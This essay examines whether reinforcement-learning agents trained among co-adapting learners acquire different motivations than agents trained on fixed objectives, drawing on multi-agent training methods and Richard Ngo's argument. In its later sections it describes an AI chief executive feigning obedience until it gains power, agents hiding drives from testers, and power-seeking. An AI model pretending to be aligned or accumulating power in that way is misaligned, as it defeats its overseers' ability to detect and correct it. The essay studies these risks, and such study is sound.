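# Do agents trained in co-adapting populations acquire different motivations from agents trained on a fixed objective?

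## What is being compared, and what counts as a motivation

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions based on what it observes, using a learned rule called a policy. Designers write a reward rule that turns events into a number, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Some agents learn alone on a task that stays the same. Others learn alongside agents that are also learning, so their task keeps changing. It is an open question whether agents trained with other learners also acquire different motivations.

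*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses the board game Go to illustrate what other agents add to a task. Suppose one player has the 19-by-19 board to itself and must surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who learns by trial and error will eventually find it and have nothing left to learn. Now suppose a second player places a white stone after each black one. Black's aim is the same, but White's stones get in the way, and the trivial puzzle becomes a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

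Much of the difficulty arises because White learns. If White always answered in the same way, Black would only face a longer puzzle, which it could also solve and then stop. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind conclude that a fixed environment limits how clever an agent can become, and that other learners can keep raising that limit. Their conclusion is about ability, and the Go example leaves open what the agent comes to want.

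### The same reward, a different problem

Let J(π) stand for the expected reward of a policy π, that is, the average total reward an agent would collect if it followed π many times over. In fixed-objective training the agent looks for the policy that maximises

J(π)

and J is the same function at the end of training as at the start. In a co-adapting population, a set of agents that learn together, it looks for the policy that maximises

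J(π, σₜ)

where σₜ stands for the policies of all the other agents at time t. The written reward rule can be word for word the same in both cases, for example one point for each unit of territory. What moves is the problem that the rule defines. A policy that is best against σ₁ may do badly against σ₂, and σ changes partly in response to π, because the others learn from what this agent does to them.

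Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy relative to other policies. In their minimal example, two players, Row and Column, each choose between A and B. While Row plays A, Column gets the same payoff either way, say 2 points, and has nothing to learn. When Row switches to B, A becomes worth 1 point to Column and B becomes worth 4, so Column has a reason to choose B. If Row's switch had cut both of Column's payoffs to 1, Column would score less but face no new challenge, because the two choices would still be equally good. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises because the agents keep adapting to one another.

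Training that involves several agents can still be fixed-objective training. If an agent's opponent has a frozen policy, the opponent is just part of the environment. Training in a simulated field with random weather is also fixed-objective, because J already averages over the weather. The contrast also applies outside games. Jaques argues in *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem* that current safety training for language models treats the user as a static environment, although real users adapt and look for the best response to whatever the model does.

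### Four descriptions of one hoarder

Saying that training changed an agent's motivations requires knowing what a motivation is, and behaviour alone is a poor guide. For example, a simulated forager might earn one point for each day it has enough to eat, in a world where food is plentiful in summer and absent in winter. After long training, it stores surplus berries in a hole in the ground and eats them in winter. At least four descriptions of its motivation fit this behaviour.

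Hoarding is a successful strategy because a forager that stores berries collects more reward than one that does not. This fact about the environment holds regardless of what goes on inside the forager, so it is compatible with each of the remaining descriptions.

Hoarding may be a habit, in which case seeing a berry near the hole makes the forager carry it, and the forager expects nothing from doing so. People have such habits too. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson (2006), in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, recall the psychologist William James's story of going upstairs to change for dinner and ending up in bed in a nightgown.

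Hoarding may serve an instrumental goal, in which case the forager stores berries only because it expects to eat them in winter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the same distinction between instrumental goals, which are means to an end, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. The paper is about assistants that learn a person's goals by watching the person's choices. It shows that if such an assistant mistakes the person's means for ends, the result in some environments is very bad, even though rewarding useful intermediate steps sounds harmless.

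The forager may instead have a drive to hoard, which is a disposition to bring about full stores that persists in places where full stores earn no reward. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, an essay on the motives of language models, defines drives a little more loosely, as relatively stable dispositions toward certain actions or outcomes. Restricting the term to outcomes excludes habits.

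Two changes to the forager's world separate the three inner causes.

| What makes the forager hoard | Winter never comes again, and the forager knows it | The hole is gone, but an unfamiliar shelf would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Goes on hoarding while the old cues are there | Stops |
| Instrumental goal | Stops | Uses the shelf, if winter is still coming |
| Drive | Goes on hoarding | Uses the shelf, winter or no winter |

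The vocabulary of AI safety can mislead here. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) recounts that Steve Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" of goal-directed systems in 2008, while Nick Bostrom described self-preservation in 2012 as a convergent instrumental value, meaning something useful for almost any final goal. In the usage adopted above, Bostrom's kind of self-protection is an instrumental goal. It may be as dangerous as a drive while it is useful, but unlike a drive, it should disappear when it stops being useful.

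### Taking the payoff away

We can therefore test for a motivation by removing the payoff, making sure that the agent can tell, and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Animal psychologists have used a version of this test, called outcome devaluation, for decades. In a 1981 experiment described by Clayton and colleagues, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet and gave them another type for free. They then gave the rats an aversion to one of the two types, away from the lever. When the lever came back, rats averse to the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than rats averse to the free ones. No pellets appeared during this last stage, so the rats could not have learned anything new from the results of pressing and must have been pressing for the pellets.

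*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sketches the same procedure for a machine. The agent learns to earn rewards by responding to cues. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and tests the agent without feedback. Withholding feedback matters even more for software than for rats. If training continued during the test, it would gradually eliminate the behaviour, and the experiment would measure how fast the agent relearns.

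The clause "the agent can tell" is the easiest to overlook. If a forager keeps storing berries because it has not noticed that winter has ended, its hoarding is a mistake and not evidence of a drive. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related worry, that an observer would infer from an agent's consistent failure that it lacks the goal, when the failure may reflect limited capability. The paper addresses this by running ordinary capability tests before altering the environment.

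Showing that a behaviour survives devaluation is not enough to show a motivation, because habits survive it too, as Schulz and Scheuber point out. Psychologists identify habits by this persistence. An experiment on language models shows how easy it is to confuse habits with motivations. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's lasting goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a temporary means, and return to emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. Of four models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back reliably. The others kept some of their profit-seeking behaviour, more so after a longer profit phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. In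 a variant with extra pressure toward profit, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with its instructions in most runs.

Although this behaviour looks like a means that has turned into an end, which Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, another of their experiments points to habit, with the models largely copying what the transcript showed them doing. They replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless strings, so there was no profit-seeking left to continue. The models still followed the pattern in the transcript, and those that had drifted more in the original experiment tended to follow it more. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result suggestive. The profit goal also came from written instructions, so the experiment helps us interpret persistence but provides hardly any evidence about what training instils.

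Real hoarders are more complicated than the simulated one. Western scrub-jays hide food to retrieve later, and Clayton and colleagues think the birds have an innate motivation to do so, because they will hide stones when they have no suitable food. In *The control of food-caching behavior by Western scrub-jays*, de Kort, Correia and colleagues (2007) found that jays kept hiding food even when doing so was never rewarded and they had no choice of where to hide it. But when they could choose between two places and hiding food was rewarded in only one, they quickly switched to that one. They adjusted what they hid just as readily. Clayton and colleagues report that jays whose buried worms were always inedible when they returned had nearly stopped burying worms by the fourth trial and buried peanuts instead, although they still preferred to eat fresh worms. Rats in a comparable study, by contrast,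 kept hiding food where it was always stolen or spoiled. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, still describe food-hiding birds as "compulsive" about hiding food.

Jays' general urge to hide food seems to outlast its payoff, while what they hide and where they hide it follow the payoff closely. An experimenter who varied only the hiding place would have concluded that jays hide food for the payoff, while one who only removed the payoff would have concluded that they are indifferent to it. For artificial agents, this means applying the test separately to a general disposition and to the particular ways of acting on it. The agent also needs something else worth doing, because an agent with no alternative loses little by carrying on.

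A behaviour that stops is also ambiguous. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* notes that two systems can act identically on almost every ordinary input and still pursue different objectives. A capable agent may also have reasons to hide a drive from whoever is testing it. This is one reason a full experiment needs controls and measurements of the agent's internal workings in addition to this simple test.

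### Three questions and four answers

"Different motivations" covers three possible changes, and they call for different evidence.

Training in a population could make agents' behaviour more social without giving them social preferences, which are motivations whose object is how well or badly other agents do. On a university campus in California, Clayton watched jays bury scraps of food while other jays were near, wait until the others had gone, and then move the scraps somewhere else. This behaviour is social because it depends on who is watching, but the jays may have been motivated only by food. Evidence of a social preference comes from choices that affect another agent's outcome but leave the agent's own reward unchanged or reduce it. Such a preference can be hostile, as when an agent burns its own berries out of spite to ruin its neighbour's store.

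To judge whether training in a co-adapting population makes agents more power-seeking, we need to know how much the task requires. A forager that stores two winters' worth of berries may be greedy, or it may be sensibly preparing for a long winter. Evidence of power-seeking has to come from situations in which the agent already has enough, knows it, and keeps acquiring resources, influence or options. These situations don't have to include other agents.

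Training in a co-adapting population might make agents more general in what they pursue. A forager might store only berries, or it might gather berries, tools and batteries in worlds that look nothing like the field where it learned. Testing this requires many unfamiliar environments. It also requires distinguishing what the agent can do in them from what it tries to do unprompted, because an agent that can hoard anything on request may have no inclination to hoard.

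A finding on one of these questions does not apply to the others. For example, an agent may build coalitions to gain influence without caring about its partners, and the agent that burns berries out of spite ends up with fewer resources than it had.

There are four main answers to the question of what a population does to its members:

- Agents get their core motivations from one another, because in a rich enough population most of what pays depends on what the others do, and only loosely on the written reward.
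- Competition selects for selfish, domineering or spiteful agents, because an agent that survives by outscoring its rivals gains from their losses as well as from its own successes.
- Interdependence selects for concern for others, because an agent that can only do well when its partners do well has a stake in how they fare.
- Other agents make no special difference, because they are one source of varied and difficult problems among several, and equally demanding training without them would produce the same motivations.

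## How other agents and generated environments change the training problem

An agent's problem can change during training because other learners share its world, the training program copies some agents over others, or an algorithm rebuilds the world as the agent masters it. These methods put different pressures on an agent. To compare them, we need to know what each one keeps and discards, and what changes in the meantime.

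### Challenges from rivals and from partners

In an autocurriculum, the agents themselves change the training problem. One of the two sources of change that Leibo and colleagues distinguish is the exogenous challenge, which comes from outside the learner. For example, a Go player faces one when an opponent finds an answer to their favourite opening. Biologists call a long series of such challenges between species an arms race.

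An endogenous challenge comes from inside a group that has to hold together. In a fishing fleet, for example, each captain gains the full value of an extra catch but bears only a share of the damage to the stock. The fleet overfishes, although every captain would be better off if all held back. The captains can agree to fine anyone who takes too much, but then someone has to patrol the water. Each captain would rather leave that to the others, so the fine creates a second problem of the same kind. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one such dilemma always produces another. They draw on human institutions and models of cooperation for support, and list a formal version of the claim and experiments that could refute it as open questions.

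An agent benefits from being good at outdoing its rivals and, within a group, from being able to control its partners or escape their control. These challenges often occur together, because a group that competes with other groups, as ant colonies do, is more likely to succeed if its members cooperate.

Other learners can also help an agent escape a local optimum, a policy that is better than anything similar but worse than something quite different. A forager that always visits the same berry bush may never discover a richer patch beyond the hill, because every short detour yields fewer berries. Alone, it can escape only by trying things that look worse, such as random detours. But if other foragers start stripping the bush, going elsewhere becomes the best option, and the forager finds the patch just by following its reward. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Their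 method, Malthusian reinforcement learning, is designed to produce it by making successful subpopulations grow until crowding pushes agents off their old solutions.

A stream of challenges does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner whose opponent always plays rock does best by switching to paper. The opponent then does best with scissors, the learner with rock, the opponent with paper, the learner with scissors, and the opponent with rock again. Each switch improves an agent's score against its current opponent, but neither agent makes overall progress because both keep cycling through the same three strategies.

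### Self-play and the need for old opponents

The simplest way to give an agent a rival is self-play, in which the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Training selects a single policy, but the opponent improves as the agent does, so it is never too strong or too weak to learn from. TD-Gammon, the first backgammon program to compete with human experts, learned this way in the 1990s. So did DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

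Training an agent only against its latest copy works poorly because the agent can forget how to beat earlier versions. Suppose version 50 beats version 49 but has lost a defence that it learned against version 10. Version 10's tactics now work again, and training can cycle. Designers therefore keep past versions and draw opponents from among them. In rock-paper-scissors, an even draw from opponents that play rock, paper and scissors gives paper an average of (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0 points. Rock and scissors also average zero, so the agent gains nothing by switching and the cycling stops. In a game with more strategies to discover, a new version has to beat the latest opponent without losing to the old ones. AlphaStar, a program that plays a real-time strategy game, trained in a league that included both past versions and "exploiters" that targeted the main agents' weaknesses, according to the survey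 *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Some forgetting is harmless. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, rediscovered several opening patterns known to human Go players and later dropped some of them, presumably because it had found better ones.

When an agent plays only against its current self, the same network controls both players. The opponent adapts, but it shares the agent's habits and blind spots, so the agent never has to deal with an opponent that behaves differently. This is one reason to train many different agents together.

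### Populations that copy their best members

Training many agents does not by itself make them interact. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, used a population to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes a network. The best settings often vary in the course of training, and trying out one schedule after another takes too long. Their method trains all members in parallel. In one version, each member repeats four steps:

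1. Train for a while with the current settings.
2. Evaluate the result.
3. If the member ranks in the bottom 20% of the population, copy the network and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. Perturb the copied settings by multiplying each one by 1.2 or 0.8.

For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.001 might rank near the bottom and copy a better agent with a rate of 0.002. It would then continue with that agent's network and a rate of either 0.0024 or 0.0016.

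The loop selects networks together with their settings. Whether anything else changes depends on the task. Jaderberg and colleagues tried the method on Atari video games and on English-to-German translation. In both cases, each member worked alone on a fixed task. Selection was relative, because a member survived by outranking others, but no member could lower another's score, so there was nothing to gain from sabotage. A population is co-adapting only if its members also affect one another's tasks.

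*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that copying whichever network is ahead is greedy because it favours whatever scores well now, and that the networks can end up worse than those trained with a good hand-made schedule. People who set learning rates by hand often keep them high for much of training and lower them late.

### Tuning what an agent gets rewarded for

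The same loop can tune rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map, and the team that captures the other's flag more times wins. The four players in each training game came from the population and were usually of similar skill, so every agent's teammates and opponents were learning too.

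Winning is a poor training signal, because a single result at the end has to account for thousands of actions. Agents that received only this signal in self-play learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, seeing a teammate capture it, or tagging an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base. Training then ran on two levels. On the lower level, reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's policy to maximise

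E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

where ρₜ is the event at time t, w is the table of internal rewards, and γ is 0.99, so that later rewards count for slightly less. On the upper level, population-based training looked for the table and the learning settings that maximised

P(the agent's team wins)

An agent that lost too often to another copied the better agent's policy, settings and reward table, and sometimes raised or lowered a copied value by 20%.

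The reward tables changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for opponents' captures doubled, and agents spent more time defending their base. The evolved rewards also improved skill. In a variant without opponents, which none of these agents had trained on, pairs trained on the game's standard points collected an average of 14 flags per match, while pairs with evolved rewards and an otherwise identical set-up collected 23.

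In this experiment, selection acted on policies, settings and reward tables at once. Each agent's teammates, opponents and learning reward changed, while the overall aim of winning stayed fixed. A population can therefore change what training reinforces in its members, depending on what works against the others. This falls short of changing their motivations, and Jaderberg and colleagues did not remove the payoff to test whether those had changed.

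The designers also limited what could evolve by choosing the 13 events and deciding in advance whether each was good or bad. Evolution could change how much an agent was rewarded for a teammate's capture, but could not turn that reward into a penalty.

### Worlds that keep pace with the learner

Difficulty can also come from the environment. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, point out that agents that compete at Go, or at pushing each other off a pedestal, are still playing the same game however good they get. They argue that such competition will never teach an agent to write poetry or invent mathematics, so the environment has to change as well.

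POET starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and builds up a collection of obstacle courses, each with its own walker. The algorithm has three tasks:

- It creates new courses by randomly altering old ones, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries out walkers on one another's courses, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

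A course can produce new courses once its walker scores 200 on it, and it counts as solved when its walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. A new course is eligible only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are far too hard or far too easy. The most unusual eligible courses have priority.

Wang and colleagues then took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch, five times each. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because falling lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost none. This is a local optimum, like the forager's bush. Making the course gradually harder, directly towards the final version, did not reliably solve the problem either. POET's walkers got past it by training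 on other courses, without facing a rival.

POET selects walkers for their scores and courses for their difficulty. The courses change in response to what the walkers learn, so this is not fixed-objective training. However, the walkers never meet. Each walker's environment contains only ground and obstacles, although the walker may inherit a network trained on another course.

POET's designers had to choose the thresholds by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a second agent to find the right difficulty instead. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. One, the adversary, designs environments such as mazes. The other two both try to solve each maze: the protagonist, which is the agent the designers actually want to train, and the antagonist, which serves as a comparison. The adversary's reward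 is the protagonist's regret:

regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is the return, or total reward, that an agent collects in the maze. The adversary and the antagonist learn to make regret larger, and the protagonist learns to make it smaller. Suppose that an agent can earn up to 1 point by reaching the goal quickly, and that the adversary is considering three mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
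|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would seal off the goal, and the protagonist would learn nothing. Under PAIRED, the adversary gets as little reward for an impossible maze as for a trivial one. The winding corridor is its best choice because the protagonist does badly there and the antagonist has shown that doing well is possible. Once the protagonist's return in the corridor rises to 0.7, regret falls to 0.1, and the adversary has a reason to design a different maze.

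True regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy, but here the antagonist stands in for that policy. If a maze is solvable but both agents fail to solve it, the measured regret is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it, even if the protagonist could learn a lot from it.

PAIRED combines a co-adapting population with a generated environment. All three agents learn, and each one's progress changes the problem for the others, but the protagonist sees only mazes. The antagonist attempts them separately, so the protagonist cannot watch it, help it or get in its way. If other learners shape an agent's motivations only by keeping its problem difficult, a hidden maze designer should have much the same effect as a visible rival, but not if what matters is dealing with others.

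### Environments and policies written by a language model

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use the language model GPT-5.2 to write both environments and policies as Python programs. The tasks include mazes with locked doors and driving in a simulated town. In each round, the model writes several variants of the latest policy, and COvolve keeps the one that does best in the newest environment. It then tests every stored policy in every stored environment and finds the mixture of policies with the best worst-case result. Finally, the model writes several new environments, and COvolve keeps the one in which this mixture does worst.

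The mixture has the same purpose as old opponents in self-play. Suppose an old policy succeeds 90% of the time in an old environment and 10% in a new one, while a new policy succeeds 50% in the old environment and 90% in the new one. If only the new policy is used, its worst success rate is 50%. Using the old policy in one episode out of three gives a success rate of about 63% in both environments, and no other mixture of the two has a better worst case.

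In the experiments, the latest policy tended to get worse at earlier environments, and the mixture largely prevented this. The mixture did not always do better in unfamiliar settings. In three standard mazes not used in training, both succeeded every time. In an unfamiliar town, the mixture averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the latest policy. An even mixture of all past policies scored only 0.13, so keeping old policies helps only with the right weights. These averages come from two runs.

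COvolve rewards environments for making policies fail but lacks PAIRED's comparison agent, so it needs another safeguard against impossible tasks. Sygkounas and colleagues use hand-written functions to keep the environments solvable.

Both sides of COvolve adapt, but it selects code and doesn't change the weights of GPT-5.2, the language model that writes the code. Any new disposition would therefore have to be in the resulting programs, such as a maze-solver with a built-in route planner, and not in the model.

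### Language models that learn alongside other agents

Other methods do change the weights of language models. Zong and colleagues use "co-evolution" only when at least two parts of a system change and each puts pressure on the other. Several kinds of training from the last few years meet this condition, which excludes agents that only exchange messages.

Self-play has moved from board games to language. In SPAG, a word game from 2024, one player tries to make the other say a secret word, while the other tries to guess it. Developers also use adversarial games for safety training. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a model misbehave, and a defender learns to refuse them. In Self-RedTeam (2025), a single model learns both roles, so its opponent improves with it, as in Go. Other projects train attackers against a separate defender, or against a team of agents that have to resist the attacks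 while doing their jobs.

Agents trained jointly as a team co-adapt cooperatively. WaltzRL trains one agent to hold a conversation and another to criticise its replies. The critic gets a reward only when its suggestions improve its partner's next response, so what counts as good criticism changes as the partner learns. Agents in a team may also leave the work to their teammates, and one method, MAC-SPGG, includes a reward designed to discourage this.

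Some systems pair a model that solves tasks with a model that writes them, and adjust the tasks' difficulty to the solver's success rate. Zong and colleagues count the task-writer as part of the environment, even when it is an agent, because it is not a peer inside the task. For the solver, this setup is closer to PAIRED than to a game against a rival.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a further stage in which policies, rewards, tasks and environments all evolve together. They present it as an idealised end point, but warn that the parts of such a system may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines.

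### Kimi K2.5: many agents, one learner

Kimi K2.5, a language model from Moonshot AI, can act as an orchestrator that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement, it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), only the orchestrator learns when the model is trained to do this. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from intermediate stages of training, and the orchestrator treats their output as observations of its environment.

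Moonshot's researchers chose this design because training all the agents at once is unstable and makes it hard to assign credit. A team can reach the right answer even if a subagent makes a mistake, or the wrong answer even if most subagents do well. The researchers replaced small subagents with larger ones partway through, but they did this according to their own plan, not because the subagents were adapting to what the orchestrator had learned. In the notation used for populations, σ changed once and was otherwise fixed.

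The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards launching subagents, because an orchestrator otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. On its own, this term would encourage the orchestrator to launch many pointless subagents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system completes the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only r_perf.

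Reducing λ₁, the weight on the reward for launching subagents, to zero does not test whether delegation has become a drive, because delegation can still save steps. Training limits the number of "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator needs 1 step and three subagents need 5, 8 and 20, the stage takes 21 critical steps. Dividing the same 33 steps of subagent work evenly reduces the total to 12. An orchestrator that keeps delegating after λ₁ reaches zero may therefore be doing so only to save steps.

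Public information about how other companies train such systems is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other industrial system in its sample whose developer had disclosed using reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also let agents work in parallel, but the survey treats their documentation as evidence of how people use the products, not of how the companies trained the models. We therefore can't tell from seeing a model work in a team whether it was trained alongside other agents that were also learning.

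## The view that agents get their core motivations from one another

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that agents in a rich enough population would get their most important motivations from interacting with one another. Ngo was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Human intelligence evolved among other humans, which Ngo considered a good reason to think that large simulated worlds of learning agents might produce AGI.

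### From gathering food to running a company

The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers will reward agents for something trivial, such as gathering virtual food. They would rather have agents that form theories of physics, invent ways to communicate or build coalitions, but such skills are hard to recognise and reward directly. A simple reward that makes agents compete and cooperate can produce them as by-products.
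2. The behaviour that matters will then depend mostly on the other agents, and much less on what earns the reward. Agents that compete for water need allies as much as agents that compete for food.
3. A few things help in almost every situation that other agents create. Ngo expects these to include gathering resources and building coalitions. Training reinforces them more often than anything else, so they are the likeliest to become core motivations, which the agent takes with it into new tasks.
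4. Later training for a real job will be brief by comparison, and it is more likely to hide such a motivation than to remove it.

Ngo bases the two stages of training on human history. Evolution gave people general skills such as abstraction, long-term memory and a grasp of what others are thinking before almost any of today's jobs existed. A few years of learning can now prepare someone for a job but leave basic biological urges in place.

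To show how this could go wrong, Ngo imagines an agent that wants to amass resources because they were reliably useful in its early training. Its developers then train it to be a chief executive, a job in which they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent might lose its old motivation, or it might realise that it will end up with more resources if it pretends to be obedient until it has more power. Either way, the developers see a good chief executive. Ngo thinks the pretence is more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the motivation means undoing what training reinforced over a very long period.

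### How an agent gets a goal, and what it does with one

In a footnote, Ngo distinguishes his argument from Bostrom's similar-sounding claim that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that already has goals, while Ngo's is about how training gives an agent its goals.

Suppose a railway company's AI chief executive wants only to make the trains run on time. By Bostrom's reasoning, it may still gather money and influence, because both help with the trains. This reasoning applies whether the agent learned alone or among a thousand rivals, and the theorems about power-seeking likewise start from an agent whose reward is already given. Once the trains run perfectly and more money can't help, this agent has no reason to keep collecting it, whereas Ngo's hoarder would continue. Only Ngo's argument predicts that the population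 itself affects what an agent wants.

Both ideas can apply at once. A chief executive that feigns obedience is using it as a means, as Bostrom describes, to satisfy a motivation left over from early training. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo says that an AI might seek power to achieve some other goal or for its own sake, as some people do.

### Does the reward matter so little?

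The prediction that researchers will reward something trivial fits the game-playing agents of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, wanted agents that could navigate, cooperate and anticipate opponents, but selected them for winning at capture the flag. The prediction fits current language models less well. By the end of Kimi K2.5's training as an orchestrator, its reward depended only on how well the system completed its tasks, which is roughly what its developers wanted.

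Even in simulated worlds, changing who benefits from the reward can change behaviour a great deal, although replacing food with water may change very little. This qualifies the claim that behaviour depends little on the reward. Suppose one forager takes a berry from another's pile. If each earns a point for every berry of its own, the thief gains a point and the victim loses one. If both earn points for the total number of berries, the thief gains nothing. In a follow-up essay, Ngo accepts that tying agents' rewards to one another's is probably the easiest way to make them cooperate. He adds that they might still learn to care about resources, because resources are as useful for helping others as for helping oneself.

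An agent may also develop core motivations without other agents. Ngo notes at the start of the essay that when a single agent trains in a complex environment, the challenges it faces there could play a similar role. A forager living alone through droughts, floods and long winters would benefit from reserves in nearly any environment, so a drive to hoard would be weak evidence that a population had shaped it. Coalition-building is better evidence because it is useful only when there are others to ally with.

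Even then, a coalition may be better evidence about the group than about its members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. A group could also appear to have aims that none of its members has. If three weak agents always band together against a strong one, each may only be trying to avoid defeat. Researchers can test whether an agent is motivated to build coalitions by checking whether it still looks for allies when it knows they are useless.

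### When a means becomes an end

Frequent reinforcement does not automatically turn a means into an end. An agent that wants food, and knows that tools help it get food, collects tools as often as an agent that simply wants tools. As long as tools always help, both agents get the same reward, so training favors neither. Their rewards differ when tools sometimes don't help, or when it takes effort to work out whether they will.

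A simple calculation shows how these two factors compare. Let p be the share of situations in which hoarding costs one point, and suppose that it earns one point in all the others. An agent that always hoards earns on average

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

An agent that works out each time whether hoarding will pay, and hoards only when it does, earns

(1 − p) − c

where c is the cost of working it out, for example in lost time. The agent that always hoards does better when c is greater than p. If hoarding backfires in 5% of situations, a drive to hoard beats careful thought as soon as thinking costs more than 0.05 points. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for things that almost never backfire, and for agents that find it hard to think ahead. The scrub-jays' persistent urge to hide food may be an example.

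However, a co-adapting population can also make exceptions more common. Once most agents hoard, others benefit from learning to raid hoards, so a large store attracts thieves. Suppose this raises the exception rate p from 5% to 30%. An agent that always hoards now averages 0.4 points, while one that thinks first averages 0.6, after losing 0.1 for thinking. Training then favours treating hoarding as a means. Whether a population instils a drive or trains it away therefore depends on how well the other agents learn to exploit it, which Ngo's argument does not establish.

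### What kind of motivation?

A 2021 essay that builds on Ngo's work proposes several axes along which motivations can differ. Applied to hoarding, four of them look like this:

| Axis | One end | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive or deliberative | The agent grabs whatever looks valuable | The agent plans how to end up with more |
| Direct or indirect | Training fixed what the agent hoards | The agent learns from its surroundings what is worth hoarding |
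| Modular or diffuse | A separate part of the network holds the motivation | The motivation is entangled with everything else the network does |
| Satiable or insatiable | The agent stops when it has enough | The agent never has enough |

The essay also distinguishes prosocial from antisocial motivations, acquisitive from abstemious ones, and aligned from misaligned ones. It treats willingness to accept correction as the most important part of alignment.

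Ngo's chief executive has to be deliberative, because a reflexive hoarder, acting on little more than habit, would take the company's money as soon as it saw the chance, and its developers would notice. It also has to be hard to satisfy, because an agent that wanted only a modest reserve might be content with a chief executive's salary. If its motivation is modular, developers who can inspect the network may be able to find and remove that motivation before it shows in the agent's behaviour.

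People inherit general tendencies, but their upbringing and culture shape much of what they come to value. Genes pass on very little information, and almost nothing that a parent has learned, so humans have good reason to be receptive to teaching. In population-based training, by contrast, a copied network keeps everything the original had learned. Agents in such a population may therefore face much less pressure to learn from one another, and may never develop the social motivations that go with teaching and being taught.

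The 2021 essay gives other reasons not to rely too heavily on evolution as a model. Natural selection always favours survival and reproduction, whereas designers can give all agents the same objective. Evolution adjusts a lineage only after its members have taken a huge number of actions, whereas software training can adjust a network after very few, which gives it more chances to correct a faulty drive. Human existence is also biased evidence, because nobody could consider the question if evolution had not produced intelligence.

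### Hiding a motivation or losing it

Ngo's argument that pretence is the easier outcome is partly right. An agent that already pretends to be obedient earns the same reward as one that has really changed, so further training with that reward does not push it to change.

But the agent will probably hoard openly at first. Each time it does, its developers penalise it, and training weakens whatever part of the network led to the hoarding. This could wear down the motivation before the agent thinks of hiding it. The single extra inference also requires the agent to understand that it is in training, expect to gain power later, and expect its motivation to survive until then. Training adjusts a network in small steps according to their effect on reward, so the number of inferences is only a rough guide to which change comes first.

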